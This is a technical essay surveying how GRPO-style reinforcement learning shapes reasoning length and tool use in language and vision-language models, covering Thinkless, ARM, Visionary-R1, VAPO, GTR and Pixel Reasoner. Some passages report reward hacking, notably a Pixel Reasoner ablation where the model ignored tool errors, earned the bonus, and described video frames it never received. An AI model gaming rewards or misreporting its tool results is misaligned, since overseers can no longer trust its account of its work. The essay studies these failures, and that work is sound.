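Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to choose between short and long responses to mathematics problems. A correct short response earned a reward of 1, a correct long one earned $1-\gamma$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a wrong response of either length earned −1. With plain GRPO, the model collapsed into the short mode, and within 120 updates it was producing fewer than 10 long responses in a batch of 1,024 rollouts.

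The reward explains part of this. If $s_S$ and $s_L$ are the success rates of short and long responses, the average rewards are $2s_S-1$ and $(2-\gamma)s_L-1$. Long reasoning has the higher average only if

$$s_S<\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)s_L$$

After one version of the cold start, the short mode solved 72% of MATH-500 and the long mode 83%, so any $\gamma$ above about 0.27 would favour short answers there. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the rates were 80% and 84%, and a $\gamma$ of 0.1 would be enough. On AIME 2024 they were 7% and 29%, and no permitted $\gamma$ would favour short answers. So the bonus can explain why the model stopped reasoning on easy questions, but not why it also stopped on hard ones.

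Fang and colleagues blame length weighting, which makes the mode token count for more in short responses. This can't be the whole explanation, because wrong short answers also get the larger weight and push the model towards long reasoning. But length weighting can make easy questions count for more than hard ones.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the model picks each mode half the time. On an easy question both modes always succeed, so short answers lead by 0.2. On a hard question short answers always fail and long ones succeed half the time, so long reasoning leads by 0.9. If the two questions counted equally, the model would move towards long reasoning. But after the cold start, short and long responses averaged 433 and 3,423 tokens on GSM8K, and 3,023 and 18,880 on AIME. With those lengths, the mode choice gets nearly seven times as much weight on the easy question as on the hard one. The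 easy question then pushes the model towards short answers about 1.5 times as strongly as the hard question pushes it towards long reasoning.

The repair in *Thinkless*, decoupled GRPO or DeGRPO, gives the mode token a fixed weight $\alpha$. Leaving out the KL penalty, rollout $i$ contributes

$$L_i=\alpha\,\ell_{i,0}+\frac{\ell_{i,1}+\dots+\ell_{i,T_i}}{T_i}$$

where $\ell_{i,0}$ belongs to the mode token and the other terms to the response. Fang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/1000, the weight that plain GRPO would give the mode token in a 1,000-token response.

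With this change, the share of long responses first rose, as the example with equal weights would suggest, and then fell as short answers became more accurate. When $\alpha$ was 0.5, however, the model settled on a mode too quickly and assigned questions to long reasoning before its short answers could improve.

The trained model used long reasoning on 13% of GSM8K questions and all AIME questions. On GSM8K, it used a third as many tokens as the original model and was slightly more accurate. On MATH-500, it used less than half as many tokens, but accuracy fell from 86.1% to 81.8%.

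A brevity bonus can be much stronger if the trainer divides by the standard deviation, which *Thinkless* does not do. For example, if a group has four short and four long responses, all correct, with rewards of 1 for short and 0.99 for long, the standard deviation is 0.005. The short responses then get +1 and the long ones −1, so a bonus of only 0.01 heavily penalizes correct reasoning. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies this kind of penalty as a cause of collapse into the short mode.

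They compute the advantage from correctness alone and add the bonus afterwards:

$$A_i=\begin{cases}A_i^{\text{GRPO}}+\delta & \text{if the response is correct and short}\\ A_i^{\text{GRPO}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the all-correct group, short responses now get $\delta$ and long ones get zero. This still favours the short mode, because raising its probability lowers that of the long mode. But the size of this effect depends on $\delta$, and the update no longer directly penalises the correct reasoning.

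Their second repair adjusts length weighting. They multiply the summed token terms of rollout $i$ by

$$w_i=\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{T_i^{-b}}{T_1^{-b}+\dots+T_G^{-b}}$$

where $M$ is a constant, and multiply the mode token's term by a further factor $\lambda$. Setting $b=1$ gives weights much like plain GRPO's, while $b=0$ gives every rollout the same weight. They found $b=0.4$ and $\lambda=10$ best. With $\lambda=1$ the mix of modes hardly changed, and with larger values the model committed to long reasoning too early.

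On a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method was on average 3.6 percentage points more accurate than always reasoning at length, and it used 43.9% fewer tokens. *Thinkless*, which Xu and colleagues ran from the same cold start, saved about as many tokens but was half a percentage point less accurate than always reasoning at length.

Other methods penalise length directly, without a separate short mode. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one such method as a baseline:

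$$r_i\leftarrow r_i-\eta\,(n_i-n^*)$$

Here $n_i$ is the length of the reasoning in rollout $i$, $n^*$ is the length of the shortest correct reasoning in the group, and $\eta$ is 0.001. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct response with reasoning 1,000 tokens longer than the shortest earns a reward of 0. One lucky guess with almost no reasoning can therefore lower the reward of every careful solution in its group.

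### Runs that reward only correct answers

The results in *ARM* suggest that GRPO itself does not favour brevity. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5 models four formats: a direct answer with no reasoning, a short chain of reasoning, code, and long reasoning. They then trained the models with plain GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no bonus for short answers. Within about ten steps, the models had settled on long reasoning.

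The result is a good test because the odds favoured the short formats. After the cold start, direct answers were the most common format and long reasoning the least common, and the training objective still divided by response length. Long reasoning won because it was much more accurate on the mathematics problems. When Wu and colleagues later forced their finished 7-billion-parameter model to use each format in turn, direct answers solved 23.1% of problems on the MATH benchmark and long reasoning solved 77.2%. (These rates come from after training, so they are only a rough guide to the gap at the start.)

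On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the same two formats scored 84.1% and 84.0%. Accuracy therefore provided almost no incentive for long reasoning, yet the GRPO-trained model still averaged 491 tokens per question. The tendency to reason at length probably carried over from the mathematics problems.

The repair, Ada-GRPO, pays more for correct answers in rare formats. If $F_i$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group use the same format as rollout $i$, its reward becomes

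$$r_i'=r_i\left[1+\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G}{F_i}-1\right)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right]$$

where $t$ is the current training step and $T$ the total. At the start the multiplier is $G/F_i$, so a lone correct direct answer in a group of eight earns 8, while each of seven correct long responses earns 8/7. By the end it is 1 for everyone, and only accuracy counts. The bonus goes to whichever format is rare, so it would protect long reasoning just as well if that were disappearing.

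The 7-billion-parameter ARM model averaged 72.0% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.2% for plain GRPO, and used about a third fewer tokens. It scored three points higher than GRPO on CommonsenseQA, using 136 tokens per question instead of 491, but more than five points lower on MATH. Wu and colleagues also tested two length-penalty methods, L1 and ThinkPrune, on CommonsenseQA, and both were less accurate than their starting models at their shortest permitted lengths. The successor model in *ARM2* (2025) adds an explicit length penalty, so its short responses are no longer evidence of what rewarding accuracy alone would produce.

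Training can bring reasoning back after the prompt has switched it off. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with thinking switched off and no reward for length. The 8-billion-parameter model's responses to AIME problems grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Words such as "wait" became ten times as common. Within each group, the responses with higher advantages already looked more like the model's output in thinking mode.

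Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model was recovering an old ability. During generation, they replaced the part of its internal activity that separates thinking from non-thinking with the original model's values, which removed 75% of the accuracy gain. Their trainer averaged over all tokens instead of dividing by each response's length, so the run is weaker evidence than ARM about plain GRPO's length weighting. It does show that an accuracy reward can strongly favour longer responses when the extra reasoning helps.

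Longer output isn't always useful reasoning. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a correct rollout may continue long after reaching the answer, and that GRPO's shared credit can reinforce the extra text too.

In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) taught a model that reads documents to answer with or without thinking, then trained it for accuracy with GRPO. The model was soon answering every question briefly and without thinking. The authors blame length weighting, but the ARM result makes it doubtful that this is the full explanation. Many document questions only require finding a name or a date, and Wang and colleagues note that long deliberation on simple questions can introduce errors. If short answers were at least as accurate on most of the training questions, GRPO could have favoured them, and the model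 could then have started answering harder questions the same way.

Their repair trains the mode token separately, with a reward based on the entropy $H$ of the choice between modes:

$$E=w_m\big[(1-a)H+a(1-H)\big]+p_{\text{think}}+p_{\text{short}}$$

The coefficient $a$ rises during training, so the reward first encourages the model to try both modes and later to commit to one. The weight $w_m$ is larger for the mode that was more accurate in the group, and the last two terms keep the model from writing anything but a mode token. The repair has its own preference for brevity, because $w_m$ includes a term that favours short answers when both modes do about equally well, unless both do badly. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present the method as free of human judgement about when to think.

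They also had to deal with small samples. If 15 of 16 rollouts use thinking and 13 of them are right, while the only short answer is also right, the short mode appears 100% accurate. They added a correction that keeps the model from switching modes based on so few samples. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) describes a more direct solution that forces half of each group into each mode. Both modes then get the same number of attempts at every question, even when the model strongly prefers one.

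## Vision-language models whose written reasoning shrinks

A vision-language model takes an image and a text question as input. Some questions, such as what colour a bus is, need almost no written reasoning, while others, such as adding up figures from a chart, may need several steps. The effect of GRPO on reasoning length should therefore depend heavily on the mix of training questions. The models in this section have no tools, so a direct answer means one with little or no written reasoning.

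*Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 272,600 question-answer pairs. The pairs came from 11 datasets of photographs, charts, tables, documents, diagrams and 3D scenes, and included no worked reasoning. Each group had eight rollouts. Rollouts were rewarded separately for a correct answer and for putting a reasoning section before the answer.

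The model could answer easy training questions correctly with a short, uninformative reasoning section, and it kept writing such sections on harder test questions. When asked to count the table entries with a p-value below 0.50, for example, it wrote only "To answer the question" in its reasoning section. Xia and colleagues call this a shortcut and say the model often relied on patterns in the question's wording and ignored the image.

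*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2026) summarises Xia and colleagues' finding as reasoning that gets shorter while accuracy rises. This slightly overstates the published evidence, which includes example outputs and test scores but no curve of response length for the plain GRPO run.

The model learned very little from GRPO that transferred to the tests, but its accuracy didn't collapse. Compared with the untrained model, it gained 0.3 percentage points on MathVista and 1.2 on MathVision, two sets of mathematics questions with images. It gained 1.9 points on MMStar and lost 3.5 on MMBench, both more general tests.

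Easy questions alone can't explain why the reasoning gets shorter. If short and long reasoning both always succeed, GRPO favors neither, as the share equation shows. Short reasoning must have some advantage, plausibly because the untrained model reasons badly about images and each extra sentence is another chance to misread something.

### Describing the image first

The remedy in *Visionary-R1* is to make the model write a detailed caption of the image, then its reasoning, then the answer. The reward becomes

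$$R_i=r_a+r_f+0.1\,r_c$$

where $r_a$ is for a correct answer, $r_f$ for following the format and $r_c$ for a useful caption. To compute $r_c$, the trainer gives the caption to the language part of the same model, without the image, and asks the original question. The caption earns 1 if the answer is right. A prompt tells the grader to reject captions that contain reasoning or conclusions, because otherwise the model could simply write the solution there.

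Xia and colleagues tested the parts separately in smaller runs. The first two rows below show models trained on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and the last two show models trained on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Untrained model | GRPO | GRPO with caption | GRPO with caption and caption reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.5 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
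| MathVision | 19.1 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| MMStar | 52.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| MMBench | 82.1 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 87.6 |

Asking for a caption helped more than rewarding a good one on all four tests. But the gains also depended on the KL penalty, which the full method lowers from 0.04 towards zero along a cosine curve. With the penalty fixed at 0.04, output length rose sharply until the model was writing long, meaningless text, then fell back to about 100 tokens. That run scored 60.9% on MathVista, below the untrained model. With the penalty fixed at 0.008, the model put brief reasoning where the caption belonged and left the reasoning section empty. The cosine schedule isn't a remedy on its own, since adding it to plain GRPO raised the MathVista score by only 0.6 points.

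These results are decent evidence that describing the image helps, but much weaker evidence that longer reasoning helps, because a caption adds both length and information about the image. A control that added the same amount of text without describing the image would separate the two effects.

### Reasoning that stops following the game

Written reasoning can also become useless without getting shorter. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model to play 24 points, a card game. The model sees four cards and must build a formula that uses all of them and equals 24, adding one number or operator at a time. A correct formula earns a reward of 10, and an illegal move or a wrong formula earns −1. At each step the model writes a thought and then an action, but the reward depends only on the actions.

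The thoughts soon lost their variety and stopped matching the cards. At two checkpoints, the model responded to different states of the game by writing that it should append 10 to the formula, and then doing so. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. Doubling the training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps didn't fix it, and neither did using a 13-billion-parameter model.

The experiments used PPO, not GRPO, so thought collapse can occur without group-relative rewards. The model kept writing thoughts throughout, so the result isn't evidence that PPO shortens reasoning. Training also failed at what it rewarded, since the success rate was 3.0% before PPO and 2.5% after.

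Success in 24 points is rare and can take more than ten moves, so the reward is a poor guide to which thoughts helped. The same PPO method worked much better on simpler card tasks, which usually take at most five moves. On one of them, success rose from 59.5% to 90.5%, and thought collapse was rare. An outcome reward can be enough when the model succeeds often and the task requires few decisions.

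The remedy, Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), adds an automated corrector. At each step, GPT-4o looks at the image and the model's thought, checks what the model recognised and how it reasoned, and rewrites the thought if necessary. In 24 points, it can also run a Python program that finds formulas equal to 24. Training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}(s,a)+L_{\text{SFT}}(s,\hat h)$$

where $s$ is the state of the game, $a$ the action and $\hat h$ the corrected thought. The first term learns from the game's reward. The second is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to write the corrected thought. The trainer keeps all past corrections and samples from the whole collection, so that the model doesn't forget the earlier ones.

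With GTR, the success rate in the game 24 points reached 17.5%. It was 11.0% when the model imitated the corrected thoughts without reinforcement learning, and 13.5% when GPT-4o played the game itself with the Python program. So the model did more than copy its corrector. In ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks, the success rate was 6% before reinforcement learning, 4% with PPO and 17% with GTR.

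GTR needed good guidance throughout training. When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the imitation term, the thoughts began to collapse again. Without the Python program, GTR brought no improvement. When they had a vision-language model score the thoughts, the average reward rose but the success rate did not. Part of GTR's advantage surely comes from the solver and from ending hopeless games early, which plain PPO didn't have. The corrector is also slow and expensive, and *GTR-Turbo* (2025) replaces it with a teacher made by merging checkpoints from the model's own training.

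### Stopping the reasoning early

Xia et al. and Wei et al. treat the loss of reasoning as damage. Tian et al. give the best reason to doubt that more reasoning is always better. They took three 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained to reason about images, and interrupted their reasoning at a comma, full stop or line break by inserting a sentence saying that time was up. The model then had to answer immediately. They repeated this at different points to measure how accuracy depends on how much of its reasoning the model has written.

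Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks during the first part of the reasoning, then levelled off, and on some benchmarks it fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend on careful inspection of images, it ended more than two points below its peak, losing most of the gain from reasoning. In one example, a model correctly counted four white cats when it stopped early, but counted five after describing them all.

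Tian and colleagues then used GPT-5 to classify the wrong answers of one of the models, Vision-R1. It attributed 55% to misperceiving the image, 33% to faulty logic and 12% to missing knowledge. They put the recoverable part of the perception errors at 32.35%. (Their introduction speaks of a majority of those errors, which would fit only if the figure is a share of all errors.)

This measure of recovery is generous because an error counts as recoverable if stopping at any earlier point gives the right answer. On a multiple-choice question, a model whose answer keeps changing gets several guesses. With one fixed stopping point, the share of errors recovered was between 4.5% and 8.8%, and the best point was 60% of the way through. These figures leave out the correct answers that stopping early would make wrong. The accuracy curves are better evidence because they reflect both effects, and they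 show a modest loss of accuracy.

The proposed cause is visual forgetting, in which the model relies more on what it has written and less on the image as the text grows. In one example from a geometry benchmark, the share of attention going to the image fell to almost nothing by the end. Some decline is expected, because attention is spread over more tokens as the text grows. Showing the image again at four places in the reasoning raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points, which is stronger evidence for visual forgetting.

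A model can also reason worse about an image than about text even when it reads the image correctly. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) gave models the same mathematics problems as text and as pictures of that text. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 75.5% of the text versions and 70.9% of the pictures, and it could correctly transcribe 92% of the picture problems it got wrong. This doesn't refute visual forgetting, because printed text is far easier to read than a crowded photograph.

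### Testing perception during the reasoning

Tian and colleagues' training method, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), keeps GRPO and adds a reward for perceiving the image accurately throughout the reasoning. GPT-5 first writes 20 short claims about each training image, half of them true and half false. It doesn't see the question, so the claims can't give away the answer. After each rollout, the trainer picks 20 random points in the model's reasoning. At each point, it adds a claim to the text so far and asks the model whether the claim is true. The model only has to answer yes or no, so the test takes little compute.

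If $c_k$ is 1 when the model judges claim $k$ correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the perception reward is

$$R_{\text{perc}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\exp\!\left(1.5\,\frac{a_k}{T_i}\right)$$

where $a_k$ is the position of the test and $T_i$ the length of the rollout. A test at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start, because perception is usually worst late in the reasoning. The total reward is

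$$R_i=r_{\text{acc}}+r_{\text{fmt}}+0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{acc}}=1]\,R_{\text{perc}}$$

so only correct rollouts can earn the perception reward. Without that condition, a model might collect it by writing almost no reasoning, since it would then judge every claim while its view of the image was still fresh.

The condition doesn't remove the incentive entirely. When every rollout in a group is correct and well formatted, only the perception reward distinguishes them, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. A short correct rollout could then score higher than a long one. This doesn't seem to have mattered much. The trained model's responses averaged 284 tokens, against 291 for Vision-R1, and gradually lifting the condition during training changed average accuracy by only 0.2 points.

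On six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.6% after GRPO and 56.0% after VAPO, which took about half an hour longer to train. Tian and colleagues tested whether the extra claims helped only by adding training data. In smaller runs, plain GRPO averaged 49.0%. Adding the claims as ordinary training questions raised the average to 49.3%, while using them as tests during reasoning raised it to 51.0%. After VAPO, accuracy kept rising until the end of the reasoning. The harm from long reasoning therefore looks like a training weakness that better training can largely repair.

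### Which questions need the reasoning

The clearest replication of the shortening comes from image classification. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, trained Qwen2-VL-2B with GRPO to identify types of aircraft, flowers, cars and pets. Reasoning length fell quickly on all four datasets and settled below the untrained model's level, while average accuracy rose from 56% to about 82%. They call the shortening "reasoning collapse" and concede that it may be reward hacking, though it isn't if the designer wants only the right label.

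Even before training, the models tended to classify images more accurately when they skipped reasoning, so training could favor short reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-2B averaged 60.5% accuracy when asked for only the answer and 55.9% when asked to reason first. The other four models they tested both ways showed the same pattern on average. But even within classification, the effect depends on what is in the picture. Reasoning helped all five models identify pets, and the cars dataset accounts for most of Qwen2-VL-2B's loss from reasoning.

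They then rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning within a set length range, and accuracy fell as the permitted length rose. The longest range was only 60 to 80 characters, about a dozen words. The experiment shows that forcing a model to write a sentence or two of reasoning can hurt classification, but it is weak evidence about long, careful reasoning. Supervised training gave a similar result. Models that learned from answers alone averaged 80.2%, while those that also learned from reasoning written by GPT-4o averaged 72.0%, with most of the gap again coming from cars.

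Other perception tasks fit this pattern. *Perception-R1* (2025) found that explicit thinking lowered performance on all four of the perception tasks it tested, including counting objects and reading text in images. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), responses from Qwen3-VL-2B became shorter during reinforcement learning while accuracy rose, and a reward for diversity stopped the model from settling on one response format. For audio, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that response length fell almost to zero under plain GRPO. A method that rewarded useful reasoning steps and kept length stable got better results, so the shortening probably hurt performance.

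Lau and colleagues provide the main evidence that responses do not generally get shorter. They used GRPO to train four models on mathematics problems shown as images, choosing for each model problems it had solved as text but failed as images. The table gives average response lengths in tokens on a separate set of such problems.

| Model | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 690 | 655 |
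| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 519 | 577 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 579 | 633 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 985 | 889 |

Of the four models Lau and colleagues trained, two wrote more and two wrote less, and none came close to answering directly. Xia and colleagues also trained one of the four, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so GRPO doesn't inevitably shorten that model's reasoning. The training data is most likely why the results differ, since competition problems are hard to solve at a glance. But Lau and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, which could explain some of the difference.

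Abstract visual puzzles also need reasoning. *VisRes Bench* (2025) found that reasoning improved every model at every level of difficulty, and that open models without it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that drops its reasoning therefore loses most of its ability to solve these puzzles.

Many tasks include some questions that require written reasoning and others that don't. *Think or Not?* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers with and without thinking on AITZ, a set of phone-navigation tasks. It found that 52.1% of the answers stayed correct without thinking, and another 14.5% were correct only without it. Skipping the reasoning does not reduce accuracy in those cases, but a model that always skips it also loses the correct answers that depended on it.

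Length is a poor guide to whether reasoning is useful. According to *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026), when Qwen3-VL models got a spatial question right without reasoning but wrong with it, their reasoning was 12% to 41% longer than average. The long reasoning may have caused the errors, or confusing images may have caused both the errors and the length. *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (2025) avoids this problem by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to solve mazes using several styles of reasoning, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. A bare list of coordinates along the path transferred best to mazes of other sizes.

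## Pixel Reasoner: a zoom tool the model learns to avoid

A vision-language model with a zoom tool can answer a question about a small detail in two ways. It can enlarge the region first, or it can rely on what it makes out in the full image. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom and then trained it with a reward for correct answers only. The tool-use rate fell from about 55% to zero in 240 training steps. (In this section, a direct answer is a rollout with no tool call, however much text it contains.)

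The model had two tools, one that crops a rectangle from an image and one that picks up to eight frames from a 16-frame video. Before any training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used them badly. When the prompt only described the tools, the model called a tool in 20.2% of rollouts, and 23.2% of those rollouts ended in a correct answer, compared with 49.5% of direct answers. Execution errors spoiled 40.6% of the tool-using rollouts, but they explain only part of the gap, since only about 39% of the remaining tool-using rollouts were correct.

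### Teaching the model to zoom

The cold start used 7,500 example rollouts, of which 5,500 used a tool. The questions were about small details in photographs, web pages and videos, and Su and colleagues knew where in each image or video the answer was. They first let GPT-4o write whole rollouts, but it sometimes made a bad crop, ignored it and still gave the right answer. A model trained on such examples might learn to ignore its crops too. So they used a fixed structure, in which the rollout describes the whole image, crops the region with the answer, describes the crop and then answers, and had GPT-4o write only the descriptions.

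In 70% of the image examples, Pixel Reasoner also inserted one or two wrong or overly large crops before the right one, to show the model how to recover. The loss excluded the wrong calls so that the model wouldn't learn to make them. The remaining 2,000 examples used text alone, on questions that didn't need a close look.

For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with selective sample replay, a method from *VL-Rethinker* (2025). The trainer samples eight rollouts per question and stores those with a non-zero advantage. All-correct and all-wrong groups leave gaps in the training batch, and the trainer fills these with stored rollouts, choosing rollout $j$ with probability

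$$P(j)=\frac{|A_j|^{\kappa}}{\sum_k |A_k|^{\kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly it prefers large advantages. After every 512 questions, it empties the store and starts sampling from the updated model. Without replay, the share of questions whose rollouts all got the same reward climbed to 90%, and performance dropped sharply.

Replay may have sped up the decline in tool use, although Su and colleagues didn't test this. In a group with seven correct direct answers and one failed tool-using rollout, the failure's advantage is seven times the size of each success's, so with $\kappa=1$ the trainer is seven times as likely to replay the failure as any one of the successes.

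### The learning trap

Su and colleagues call the decline a learning trap and give two causes. The model is much worse at using its new tools than at reasoning in text, so tool calls lead to more wrong answers. It can also do well on many training questions without the tools. As the model calls the tools less, it gets less practice and has little chance to improve at using them.

A made-up example shows why both causes matter. Direct answers are right 80% of the time on plain questions and 20% of the time on detailed ones. On both kinds of question, a model that uses the tool badly is right 50% of the time, and one that uses it well is right 80% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy of tool use minus that of direct answers, $s_T-s_D$, counting every question equally.

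| Training questions | Clumsy with the tool | Skilled with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds plain, one-third detailed | −10 points | +20 points |
| All detailed | +30 points | +60 points |

Tool use usually declines only when the model is bad at using the zoom tool and most questions can be answered without it. But guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question is right 25% of the time, so a model that is very bad at zooming could learn to guess even if every question required a zoom.

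Helm and Gurevych (2026) provide the best direct evidence for the trap in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*. They tested the cold-started model on InfographicVQA, a set of questions about infographics that also supplied some of Pixel Reasoner's training questions. On the same questions, the model scored 79.9% with the tools switched off and 75.5% with them on. A model they trained without any tools scored 85.5%, higher than every tool-using model they tested on this set, so the questions evidently didn't need zooming.

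Helm and Gurevych also reproduced the collapse. They trained the cold-started model further on Visual Probe, a set of hard visual search questions, rewarding only accuracy. The tool-use rate stayed between 60% and 90% for roughly the first third of training, then fell almost to zero. The trap explains this collapse less well, because the questions were hard and about 85% of tool calls initially succeeded.

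However, a call can run without errors and still enlarge the wrong part of the image. *From Illusion to Intention* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with *Pixel Reasoner*, reports that zooming spiked and then dropped to almost nothing under an outcome reward. Early zooms often showed misleading regions, and accuracy improved in rollouts without zooms but got worse in rollouts with them. The clumsiness that matters may therefore be mostly in choosing where to zoom.

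### From two constraints to a bonus

Su and colleagues' remedy starts from two requirements. On every question $x$, the tool-use rate $p(x)$ should be at least $H$, and no rollout should use more than $N$ operations. Training should maximise accuracy subject to

$$p(x)\ge H,\qquad n_i\le N$$

where $n_i$ is the number of operations in rollout $i$. The standard way to handle such constraints, Lagrangian relaxation, subtracts a charge for each violation from the reward:

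$$r_i-\lambda_1\big(H-p(x)\big)-\lambda_2\,(n_i-N)$$

This has two problems. With $N=1$, a rollout that makes no calls earns an extra $\lambda_2$, so the model gets paid for avoiding the tool. The $\lambda_1$ term is also the same for every rollout of a question, so it vanishes when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Su and colleagues therefore cut both terms off once their constraint holds, and give the first one only to rollouts that used a tool:

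$$r'_i=r_i+\alpha\,\max\big(H-p(x),0\big)\cdot\mathbf{1}[n_i>0]+\beta\,\min(N-n_i,0)$$

The middle term is the curiosity bonus, and the last is a penalty for excessive calls ($\beta$ here is unrelated to the KL penalty). Pixel Reasoner uses $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.05$, $H=0.3$ and $N=1$. The table shows the results for a group of eight rollouts if each one that uses the tool calls it once. The last column assumes that the eight answers are all correct or all wrong.

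| Tool-using rollouts | Tool-use rate | Bonus for each | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.0875 | +2.65 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.025 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |

The bonus disappears once three rollouts use a tool, because the rate is then above $H$. Each call after the first lowers a rollout's reward by 0.05, so if only one rollout uses a tool and it makes three calls, its reward is 0.0125 lower than that of a rollout with no calls. Unlike the bonuses in some other systems, this one never grows with the number of calls.

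The bonus works mainly on questions where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, from which the model would otherwise learn nothing. In those groups, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the bonus, just as it magnifies a small bonus for brevity. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the bonus has very little effect. It is at most 0.0875, which looks too small to offset a gap of 26 percentage points in accuracy. If four of seven direct answers are right and the lone tool-using rollout is wrong, the bonus only changes that rollout's advantage from −1.00 to −0.86. The bonus also encourages tool calls that lead to wrong answers, as long as the direct answers are wrong too.

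The bonus can't make the model resume using a tool that it has stopped calling. If none of the eight rollouts contains a call, none of them gets the bonus.

### What the bonus changed

With the bonus, the tool-use rate fell for the first 50 steps, stayed flat for about 150 more, and then rose to around 80% of training rollouts. The bonus can't explain most of that rise, because it is zero on any question where the rate exceeds 30%. By then, zooming was probably producing more correct answers, and Su and colleagues found that the difference in accuracy between answering with and without zooming had narrowed.

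Pixel Reasoner tests the finished model on V\* (small details in large photographs), TallyQA-Complex (counting), MVBench (video) and InfographicVQA. Each ablation removes one part of the method. The figures are accuracy in per cent, except for InfographicVQA, which uses a text-similarity score.

| Model | V\* | TallyQA | MVBench | InfographicVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.4 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 80.7 | 70.9 |
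| Cold start only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| No curiosity bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| No cold start | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 75.2 |
| No correction examples | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 77.5 |

In 2025, these were the best results for an open model on all four tests, and the V\* score beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.2%.

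The bonus added about 2.5 points on average. The model that stopped using its tools still improved by five points over the cold start, and it did at least as well as the original model on every test. On V\*, training without the bonus achieved 10.7 of the 13.9 points that Pixel Reasoner gained over the original model. Helm and Gurevych likewise attribute about 80% of the gains in earlier work on zooming to further training on the task, because a model they trained without tools achieved that share.

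The run without correction examples did worst of the reinforcement learning runs. Its tool-use rate initially rose, but its calls failed more and more often. The model ignored the error messages and answered from text reasoning, which earned it both the bonus and the reward for a correct answer. Su and colleagues call this reward hacking. In one failed call they show, the frame-selection tool returned an error and the model then described the frames as if it had received them. Wang and colleagues also found that simply rewarding zooms increased their number without improving them.

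Without the cold start, the tool-use rate began at about 20% and fell to zero, even with the bonus. But when Helm and Gurevych trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same bonus and no cold start, the model learned to zoom. It averaged 74.3% on four benchmarks of detailed images, compared with 72.3% for the original Pixel Reasoner. They also switched to absolute pixel coordinates for the crops, which may have made the tool easier to learn.

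It is unclear how much the finished model depends on its zoom. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) found that the model zoomed on more than 94% of questions, but zooming raised its score by only 2.6 points on V\* and lowered it by 1.1 points on HR-Bench 8K, a test with very large images. Helm and Gurevych measured gains of 6.8 points on V\* and 9.6 points on HR-Bench 8K.

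### Learning the tool first

In a rollout, a model decides whether to use a tool before it decides how. Helm and Gurevych point out that it should learn how first, since it can't judge when a tool is worthwhile until it can use the tool well. Dong, Sahin and colleagues at Amazon put this into practice in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their method, ToolsRL, trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO in two stages, without a cold start. The model can zoom, rotate or flip an image, and draw lines or points on it.

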